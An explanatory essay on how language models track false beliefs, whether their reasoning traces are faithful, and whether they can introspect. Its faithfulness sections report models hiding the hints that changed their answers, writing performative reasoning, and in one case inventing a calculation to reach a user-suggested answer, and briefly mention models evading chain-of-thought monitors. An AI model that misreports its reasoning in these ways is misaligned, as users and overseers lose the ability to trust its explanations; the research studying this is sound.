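a[1] = 'S'

The question is what b[1] is. Python counts from zero, so b[1] is the second item in b. The answer is 'R', because b is a separate copy and did not change when a did. If the second line were "b = a", both names would refer to the same list and the answer would be 'S'.

In all three tasks, a record becomes outdated when the situation it describes changes. Each task also has a version in which the record is up to date, because Alice watches the truck move, the photographer arrives later, or the code makes no copy.

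To find the heads involved, Sahin and colleagues ran the model on two prompts and copied one head's output at the last token from the first run into the second. They measured how many logits this moved the model towards the answer they predicted. Logits are the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, and a shift of one logit multiplies the odds of one answer over another by about 2.7.

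Some pairs of prompts had the same answer, but the information was out of date in only one of them. In the first prompt, the truck moves from Elm to Juniper without Alice's knowledge, so she would go to Elm. In the second, it moves from Juniper to Elm while she watches, so she would also go to Elm. If a head signals that Alice's information is out of date, copying its output from the first run into the second should push the answer towards Juniper, where the truck used to be. In Qwen, the heads that had this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48.

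Other pairs had different answers but matched on whether the record was out of date. The heads that mattered for these pairs were mostly in layers 36 to 46. So the middle layers detect a mismatch between the record and the world, and later layers retrieve the answer. Only five heads belonged to both groups in the belief stories.

When a pair differed in both respects, a head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler cases. Across all 1,920 heads in Qwen, this sum correlated with the actual effects at r = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the mismatch effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. The correlation for the sum was nearly the same in Gemma. The effects of detecting a mismatch and fetching an answer therefore seem to add together, with little extra processing when both change.

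The pattern of mismatch effects across heads was similar for beliefs, photographs and code, but the same heads might still carry different signals in each task. To check this, Sahin and colleagues calculated how the outputs of 22 mismatch heads differed between outdated and up-to-date photographs. They then shifted the outputs of these heads in that direction, by an amount typical for beliefs, while Qwen processed belief stories.

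On belief questions, directions learned only from photographs moved the model towards the opposite answer by 23.2 logits more than a random adjustment did. They were at least as effective as directions from the belief stories themselves, which moved it by 20.9, while directions from code moved it by 15.6. Transfer was weaker the other way, with belief directions having only 68% of the effect of photograph directions on photograph questions. On code questions, directions from the other two tasks had less than 40% of the effect of code directions.

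In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so the heads might signal "first location mentioned" rather than "out of date". Using code instead of stories, the researchers could vary these separately. The heads' outputs corresponded much more closely to whether the code made a copy than to the item's position. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts also still changed the model's preference when the answer was in the same position in both.

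How the mismatch signal affects the answer is less certain. When the researchers altered a related signal just before the last group of answer heads, those heads shifted their attention from the old location to the new one, or the reverse. But this changed the answer to the other location in only 31% of true-belief stories and 5% of false-belief stories. Undoing the change in the heads' queries reversed 58% of the shift in the model's preference in true-belief stories and 21% in false-belief stories. Redirected attention therefore explains only part of the effect.

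Sahin and colleagues suggest that their results and the lookback mechanism may describe parts of one process. The mismatch signal would determine whether the model uses the old or the current information, and a lookback would then find the right word.

### The comparison with the human brain

Neuroscientists have used the same comparison between stories about beliefs and stories about photographs. Both require people to keep an outdated record apart from the present facts, so if a brain area responds more to the belief stories, the general difficulty of handling outdated information doesn't explain the difference.

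The best-known candidate is the right temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain, above the ear. *Similar Brain Activation during False Belief Tasks in a Large Sample* reports that in scans of 462 adults without autism, this area, its counterpart on the left and several others responded more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* reports the same contrast in similar areas.

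Critics doubt that the response is specific to minds. An area in nearly the same place becomes active when something unexpected shifts people's attention, and one study concluded that a single region might do both. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, argued from more detailed scans that there are two neighbouring regions. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites work linking the wider area to perspectives in general, including those that don't belong to a mind. Brain scans also share a weakness with classifiers, which is that they record activity without changing it.

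Even if the usual interpretation is right, Qwen's mismatch heads are not a counterpart of the right temporoparietal junction. Sahin and colleagues cite evidence that activity there reflects what a person believes, but not whether the belief is true. The mismatch heads signal that a record is out of date without specifying what it contains, which is nearly the opposite.

A closer match to the human area could exist elsewhere in the model. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) adapted the brain-scanning method to look for units in language models that responded differently to stories about mental states and to control stories. An earlier study that used very few stories had found no strong evidence of a theory-of-mind network in models, but Tsvilodub and colleagues used a much larger set and found causal evidence of one. They also found suggestive evidence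 that models use part of the same network to work out what speakers mean. That would make its role broader than tracking false beliefs, but still more social than detecting mismatches.

### Whether a mismatch detector can be part of a theory of mind

The photograph result raises doubt about whether Qwen has a theory of mind, but doesn't settle it. A photograph has no desires and doesn't act. If the network handles Alice's belief in the same way as a photograph, it may not represent that her belief and her wish for tacos will together send her to Elm Avenue. Someone who defines theory of mind as an understanding of mental states as causes of behaviour would also want evidence that the network represents this link.

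However, a theory of mind has to be built from parts, some of which will also have other uses. People need memory to follow the Sally-Anne story, but this doesn't make their understanding of Sally any less real. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds fail the photograph task as well as the Sally-Anne task, which suggests that children's success also depends partly on general abilities. The important question is whether the network combines the general parts into something that represents a particular person's belief.

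A model can't work out what someone believes from a mismatch signal alone, if that signal only marks a belief as out of date. Suppose Luis thinks the meeting is in room 4, while another colleague, Priya, heard about an earlier plan and expects it in room 6. Both beliefs are out of date, so the signal would be the same for both. The model must also connect each belief to the right person. The lookback mechanism makes these connections for simple stories, and the model's answers depend on them. This is better evidence that a model represents beliefs than the mismatch signal is.

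The photograph result also leaves open how the network determines that a belief is out of date. Sahin and colleagues changed internal states only at the last token of the prompt. By then, the network had already reduced very different clues to a similar signal, whether Alice had driven out of sight, the photographer had come too early, or the code contained the word "copy". Working out what Alice could see arguably involves the most reasoning about a mind, and GPT-4 had trouble with this step when the containers were transparent. Steele and colleagues confirmed that the step affects the answer. When they changed which of two painters a character had seen, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. But they did not find the part of the network responsible for this step.

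*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how models work, reports that a few "belief heads" in the Pythia models develop during training alongside the ability to answer questions about beliefs. These heads might be specialised for beliefs, but a head that is important for belief questions can be equally important for questions about photographs, as Qwen's mismatch heads are.

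The photograph result therefore weakens the argument that passing a false-belief test requires a special faculty for understanding minds. It doesn't show that models lack such a faculty, and Sahin and colleagues explicitly allow for belief-specific processes. They propose testing the same heads on stories where characters hold different beliefs, or where one character has a belief about another's belief. If changing the signal for Luis didn't affect the belief the model attributes to Priya, the mechanism would look much more like a theory of mind.

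Most of these findings come from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and from short stories in which one thing changes. The leading commercial models may work differently, and outside researchers can't inspect them in this way. The experiments also required an immediate answer of a word or two, so the network had to work out the belief within its layers. A model that writes a reasoning trace can do some of this work in the text instead, outside the internal states these studies examined.

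## Whether the reasons a model gives produced its answer

A chatbot that gives a good reason for answering "basket" may have reached the answer in some other way. Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons a model states are the ones that produced its answer. Researchers study it both in explanations that a model writes after answering and in reasoning traces, which come before the answer and so could have helped produce it.

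### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. Suppose Dana leaves a party early. She has a train to catch in the morning, and she also finds the host boring. Either would justify leaving. If boredom made her leave, the train was a reason she had but not the reason she left. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action.

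For a language model, this suggests two conditions. The network must have an internal state whose content matches the stated reason, and changing that state must change the answer. In Sally's case, a state would have to represent that she missed the move, and altering it should make the model answer "the box". The mismatch heads that Sahin and colleagues found in Qwen partly meet the second condition, since altering their output shifted the model's preference between the two locations. But they match the stated reason only loosely, because they also respond to outdated photographs.

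Davidson later noticed that a reason can fit an action and cause it without being the reason the person acted. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could do this by letting go unnerves the climber so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused him to let go, but he did not let go in order to fulfil it. Experiments on networks can mislead in a similar way if changing a state only disrupts the model. The answer should therefore change in the way expected from the stated reason, and not just become less accurate.

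Daniel Dennett doubted that each reason needs an internal state of its own. He thought that we attribute beliefs and reasons to something to make sense of its behaviour as a whole, and that an attribution is right if it does this well. He recalled a programmer saying that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to chase the queen around the board, but nothing in the program represented that thought. By this standard, a chatbot's stated reason is correct if it fits how the model behaves across many cases. Most tests of faithfulness look for causes, in line with Davidson's view, though one recent test is closer to Dennett's.

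### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, works out 36 + 59. They broke the network's activity down into features, patterns that each seem to stand for something recognisable, and followed how these affected each other. Two calculations ran in parallel. One made a rough estimate by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other found only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

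When the researchers asked Claude how it got this answer, it described the method children learn at school: adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The network did combine the 6 and the 9, but the researchers found no carrying, and Claude's explanation left out the rough estimate, which was a large part of how the network reached the answer. Their method leaves some of the network's activity unexplained, so they could have missed a carrying step, although the calculations they found are enough to produce the answer.

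The researchers also checked that the last-digit features affect what the model writes. The same features were active when Claude predicted the year in a journal citation, which required adding a volume number ending in 6 to a starting year ending in 9. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The mistaken explanation makes sense given how the model learned. Training rewarded it for predicting correct sums, and the network developed its own way of producing them. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method. Nothing in this training required the explanation to match the calculation.

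### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a network in this way is slow, and outside researchers can't do it with most commercial models, so they more often plant a hint in the question and check whether the model mentions it. In one such test from 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) for a new question, but they gave reasons based on the subject matter and didn't mention the pattern.

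Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning trace 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to twelve models with publicly available parameters, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six types of hint. The procedure was as follows:

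1. Ask the model the question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model changes its answer to that option.
4. For these cases only, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer-changing hints that the trace acknowledges. Overall, it was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276 cases). It ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size.

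These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young used two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the other, software searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the traces where it found none. The table shows the percentage of influential hints that each method counted as acknowledged. It omits the sixth type of hint, which changed the order of the options instead of adding text.

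| What the hint tells the model | Claude as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags in the question list this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

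A trace can mention the professor and then argue for the professor's answer as if the argument were independent of the hint. The word search counts this as an acknowledgment, but the trace is misleading about why the model changed its answer. Claude's judgement fits Davidson's distinction better because it concerns the hint's role, not just its presence in the text.

Young found an acknowledgment rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure. Possible explanations include more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and an updated version of the model. Neither number is therefore a fixed property of DeepSeek-R1. Some of the unacknowledged hints may also have had no effect, because a model's answer can change between runs and land on the hinted option by chance. Omitting the hint from the explanation would then be accurate.

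A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler possibility is that developers train models to give users short answers about the subject, which leave out most of the trace. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn that the hint mattered.

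In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested eleven models, which mentioned a hint without prompting in 20.7% of trials. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the 20.7% covers all trials with a hint, including those where the model ignored it, and omitting a hint that made no difference is not unfaithful. The follow-up answers are also weak evidence, because the original question was still in the conversation. A model could find the hint by processing the text again, whether or not it had affected the first answer.

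Telling the models in advance to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but with the same instruction they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none. A model's statement that it noticed a hint may therefore reflect what the user seems to expect.

Anthropic's researchers saw what an unacknowledged hint did inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for 5 times the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4 by hand. Claude wrote out a calculation in which the cosine came to about 0.8. Its internal features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would give the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4 or for division by 5 made 0.8 less likely, and suggesting a different answer changed the calculation Claude wrote. When the problem instead required the square root of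 0.64, which Claude can work out, its features matched the steps it wrote and the user's suggestion did not change the result. The same model can therefore describe its reasoning faithfully on one problem and unfaithfully on another.

### Cutting or altering the trace

Another approach is to alter the trace. Suppose a model writes, "Three boxes of 8 make 24 eggs. Nine broke, so 15 are left." Researchers can cut the trace after the first sentence and ask for the answer immediately. If the model still answers 15, it did not need to write the second sentence. They can also change the 24 to 26. If the model then answers 17, it is using the written number. If it still answers 15, it may not be using the trace, or it may have corrected the error.

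Tamera Lanham and colleagues applied such tests to Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They found that how much the answer depended on the trace varied considerably from task to task. If a model settles on its answer before writing the reasoning, they call the reasoning post-hoc, but they warn that it can still be faithful. For example, a doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and only then list, correctly, the features that gave it away. A trace that does change the answer may still omit what made the model write that trace.

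*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) turns the cutting test into a score. An attempt gets 1 if the model gives a different answer without the reasoning and 0 if it gives the same one, so a score of 0.40 means that removing the reasoning changed the answer in 40% of attempts. Because this measures whether the reasoning was necessary, a model scores lower on easy questions it could have answered without reasoning, even if the reasoning accurately describes how it reached the answer.

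Sometimes a model's written reasoning is enough to raise doubts about whether it produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often follow reasoning with invalid steps, especially on harder problems. Unless the errors cancel out, the model did not get the right answer from the steps it wrote.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

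If a model settles on its answer early, its internal states may reveal the answer long before the trace does. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. At many points in each trace, they compared three ways of identifying the model's final answer. They trained a classifier to predict it from the internal states so far, interrupted the model and made it answer, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace and judge whether it already indicated an answer.

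The results depended on the questions. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the classifier and the forced answers were often right at the start, well before Gemini could find an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast accuracy rose for the classifier and for Gemini. A difference of zero means that the two improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the exams was smaller for GPT-OSS, which had a difference of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

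In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose from four options what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before the model had written anything, the classifier gave one option a probability of more than 90%. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, while the classifier's prediction barely changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

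Another question was about what a line of Python code would print. At first, the classifier predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. Late in the trace, the model wrote that the question was about Python 3 and corrected its answer, and the classifier's prediction changed at about the same point. Signs of reconsideration like this were generally more common when the model was uncertain. They appeared in about 4.5% of steps in ordinary MMLU traces, compared with 2% of steps in traces where the classifier was at least 90% confident throughout. These signs are therefore related to changes inside the model, although Boppana and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether they came before or after those changes.

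An early answer doesn't make the stated reasons false. DeepSeek-R1 may have chosen its answer based on what "New World Order" meant and then written down correct grounds for it, like the doctor in the rash example. But the trace misrepresents the process, since it reads as if the answer were still open. The forced answers support the classifier's predictions. A classifier can pick up information that the network doesn't use, but the forced answers show that the model could use this information straight away.

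### Similar reasoning for opposite answers

If the reasons in a trace produce the answer, we might expect them to change when the answer does. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models factual questions and gave them documents with wrong answers. In one condition, the model received its own earlier answer before the document. In another, it received instructions to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the wrong answer in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other.

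The reasoning in these pairs was very similar. Its similarity averaged 0.784 on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, compared with 0.817 for pairs where the answer stayed the same and 0.140 for reasoning about unrelated questions. When asked about Tsutomu Seki's occupation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled both times that he was a Japanese astronomer who co-discovered a comet and taught guitar. It followed a document that described him as a politician one time, suggesting that there might be another man of the same name, and rejected the document the other time.

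Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the text displays what the model knows and has little to do with its decision. But the comparison left out phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which may be the stated reason when a model chooses between a document and its own memory. The two conditions also had different instructions, which would give a person grounds to treat the same facts differently. The similarity shows that the recited facts do not explain the choice, but a model could still have given its real reason in the omitted phrases.

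The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For obscure facts, the ratings were slightly higher when a model had known the answer beforehand, with a correlation of 0.134, which explains about 2% of the variation. Models also accepted the document more often when their confidence was lower. The study tests for correlations and does not establish what caused any particular answer.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested for causes inside five small open models. They had each model answer a question directly and again after writing a trace, and kept the cases where the answers agreed. A tool called a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's activity into many individual features, showed which features were active just before the answer in each run. The researchers then removed the features that the two runs shared from the direct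 run and measured

Δp = p(answer before removal) − p(answer after removal)

If removing the shared features lowers the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.3, Δp is 0.5, which suggests that the answer depended on those features. Removing the same number of other active features typically had almost no effect, so the drop was not due to general damage to the model.

However, the amount of overlap was a weak guide to its importance. When the overlap was above the median, Δp was above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Some features that mattered for the answer did not match anything in the wording of the trace, and the most active features did not account for all of the trace.

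The test comes closer to Davidson's second condition than the hint experiments do, because it changes internal states directly. It is weaker on the first condition. The shared features might represent the topic of the question or its exam-like style, and a high Δp does not show that any sentence in the trace describes them. To connect a particular reason with an answer, researchers would need to find the features that represent that reason and change only those.

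### Explanations that help predict a model

The evidence so far comes largely from looking for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether explanations are useful for predicting what a model will do next, which is close to Dennett's standard. In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's details, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details, such as age. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

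gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.1 / 0.3, or about 0.33. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains between 0.11 and 0.37. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend.

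Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle it had stated can't have decided both cases, and the sex of the victims apparently made the difference.

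When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most likely to mislead about the role of education and occupation. Sex and race made no difference to how often the explanations misled, which suggests that such failures don't mainly come from models hiding their prejudices. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

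*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical about models' explanations of themselves, but argues that existing tests do not suit these explanations. A model given the same prompt twice can produce different answers and different explanations, so a single run is weak evidence either way. GPT-5.2 answered each version of the dilemma only once, so its change of answer could have been random. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair, which makes that less likely.

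An explanation can correctly predict a model's answers without describing how the model produced them. Someone who believes that Claude carries the 1 will correctly predict that it answers 95, along with its answers to many other sums, even though Claude adds in another way. The explanation might still be a reasonable summary of what the model can be relied on to do, which would meet Dennett's standard, but it is false by Davidson's.

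Models' own explanations were more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This result is harder to explain as a summary that happened to be right, and Mayne and colleagues take it as a sign that models have some access to their own decision-making that outsiders lack.

### Problems that need a written trace

A reasoning trace is more likely to have helped produce the answer when the model can't solve the problem without one. In *Opening the Black Box*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point to problems that require more steps as they get longer, such as finding whether a chain of connections joins two points in a large network. The longer ones need more steps than a single forward pass allows, so the model has to write some of the steps down.

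Experiments fit this account. Pan and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which traces helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic, and much less with questions that depend on knowledge. They also describe attention heads that carry results forward from earlier steps in a trace, for example by attending to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5". The GPQA-Diamond results also fit it, since DeepSeek-R1's answers could rarely be recovered until it had written much of its trace.

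Such traces may still be incomplete. A model may need to write out a long calculation but omit the hint that determined which answer it was aiming for. But the main steps are harder to conceal when later steps depend on them. Research cited in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* found that models struggled to evade a monitor on tasks that required a written trace. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better base models and some changes in network design improve reasoning without a trace, so fewer problems may require one in future.

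### How well people know their own reasons

People also misreport why they did things. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had influenced them.

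Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an experiment by Norman Maier that resembles the tests with planted hints. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to a cord and making it a pendulum. When asked how they got the idea, they typically said that it had just dawned on them. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

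These people clearly solved a problem, even though their accounts were mistaken. Likewise, a model may have reasoned even if its explanation is unfaithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was wrong, but the network still calculated the right sum. The comparison removes one argument against machine thinking, but it doesn't make models' explanations more trustworthy. Knowing that a human might also have misreported the reason doesn't help a bank find out why a model rejected a loan application.

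The comparison also fits some failures better than others. Maier's participants apparently did not realise that the cord had influenced them. In many of Young's tests, the model mentioned the hint in its trace but left it out of its answer, which is more like copying a neighbour's exam answer and making up a separate justification for it.

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can usually report what is on their minds while they work on a problem, but often have to guess when someone later asks why they did something. A reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud in that the model writes it while working on the problem, and Claude's explanation of its addition resembles the later guess. But a person who thinks aloud would have much the same thoughts in silence, while a model's later steps can depend on the words it has already written.

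Nisbett and Wilson found that people's explanations of their own behaviour often matched the guesses of observers who had only heard the situation described. They concluded that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences people, such as the idea that shoppers choose stockings for their quality, and that these beliefs produced the mistaken reports. A model trained on human explanations has plenty of chances to learn the same beliefs. Mayne and colleagues ran a version of this test by comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models, and the model's own explanations did better. This doesn't mean that models know their reasons better than people do, since Nisbett and Wilson deliberately chose situations in which people were likely to be wrong.

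## Whether a model can report its own internal states

Mayne and colleagues took their results as a sign that models have some access to their own decision-making, which in people is called introspection. A true statement about oneself is not enough to demonstrate introspection. A chatbot that describes itself as a neural network is right, but developers trained it to write this, and it would do so whatever was happening inside it. A chatbot may also write that it is unsure about a hard question because people usually do, and happen to be right.

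### When a true report is introspective

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and the state it describes must cause it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. This influence must stay inside the network, which excludes a model that infers its state by rereading its earlier replies. The network must also register that it is in the state, not merely express it.

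Lindsey explains the last condition with an example. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it tends to produce the word "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin its reply with "I am thinking about" and then add "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and the state caused it, but nothing in the network had detected the state before the word appeared.

Philosophers add that introspection gives people privileged access to their own minds. People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, for example, while everyone else has to rely on outside evidence (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026). Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to machines in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. By their definition, a model introspects if it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any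 that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires only that an introspective report be accurate and that the state it describes help to cause it. Song and colleagues object that a patient who reads a thermometer and correctly reports a fever would meet this standard. The fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

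Their experiments concern temperature in another sense, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models did no better than chance, and no better than other models that saw the same request and sentence. However, temperature may be an unfair test, because the software applies it after the network has calculated its scores for the next token.

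### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared a model with an outsider who had studied its behaviour. For example, they asked what the second letter of a model's answer would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". With Llama 70B as the model to predict, the procedure was as follows:

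1. Record Llama's answers to many prompts, and train it to answer questions about them, such as what the second letter would be.
2. Collect the trained Llama's answers, and train GPT-4o on the same number of questions about them.
3. Ask both models about Llama's answers to new types of prompt, without letting them write any reasoning.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. With more training data, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself.

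Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's predictions about itself would change when its behaviour changed. They trained GPT-4o further on answers from Claude. This changed how it responded, but the training included no new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised a description of itself should have kept predicting the old answers.

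To predict the second letter, the network probably works out the answer it would give and then reads off the letter, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Someone asked whether the next animal they name will have "a" as its second letter can do the same by thinking of an animal, without observing how they came to think of it. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Lindsey prefers to call such abilities self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to current internal states.

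Self-simulation may not give privileged access either. An outsider could run Llama on the prompt with about the same amount of computation and read the answer. A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself. According to Lindsey, later work by Song and others found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, but have no extra advantage in predicting themselves.

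Results since then have been mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave, though the extent of this access varies between models and tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models of about 8 billion parameters, training each to judge claims about its own behaviour and about the other's. Each model judged claims about the other as well as the other judged claims about itself.

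### Inserting a concept into the network

Lindsey's main experiment tests the causal condition directly by changing an internal state and asking the model about it. To find a pattern of activity for "bread", Lindsey recorded the network's activity when Claude was asked to talk about bread, then subtracted its average activity for other words. Adding the result to the activity in one layer gives

h′ = h + αv

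where h is the original activity, v is the pattern for bread and α sets the strength. The prompt told Claude that researchers could insert thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

A trial counted as a success only if Claude reported an inserted thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because inserting a concept, such as bread, also makes the model more likely to mention it. A model that wrote "bread" first could notice the odd word in its own reply and infer that the concept had been inserted.

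Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials across 50 concepts when the patterns were inserted at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. To check whether the insertions simply made Claude more likely to say yes, Lindsey also inserted the patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. Claude didn't answer yes any more often than it did without them.

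In most trials, though, Claude failed. If the insertion was weak, it usually noticed nothing, and if it was too strong, the concept took over the reply. In one trial, Lindsey inserted "ocean", and Claude denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Claude often described how a thought felt, for example as a light turned on in a dark room. Lindsey could not check these descriptions and warns that Claude may have made them up. When Lindsey asked only whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the insertion.

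### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

Claude's 20% counts only trials in which it both noticed an insertion and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an insertion when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Excluding incoherent replies, Llama reported 31.7% of insertions at the layer where it did best, but identified the concept in only 12.9% of trials.

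Qwen named an incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models could partly detect the content, we would expect errors related to the inserted concept, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then make up what it was. They think correct guesses occur because the insertion itself makes the model talk about the concept.

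To test this further, they made "Bread" the model's previous reply before inserting the same concept. This raised Qwen's rate of correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its rate of detection by at most 11.4. The two rates did not rise together, which suggests that identification and detection depend on different processes.

Some of the apparent detections may reflect suggestion. At a layer and strength where Qwen otherwise performed well, Lederman and Mahowald asked it whether a researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. With a thought inserted, it answered yes 29% of the time. It also agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported inserted thoughts more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so suggestion does not explain all of the detections.

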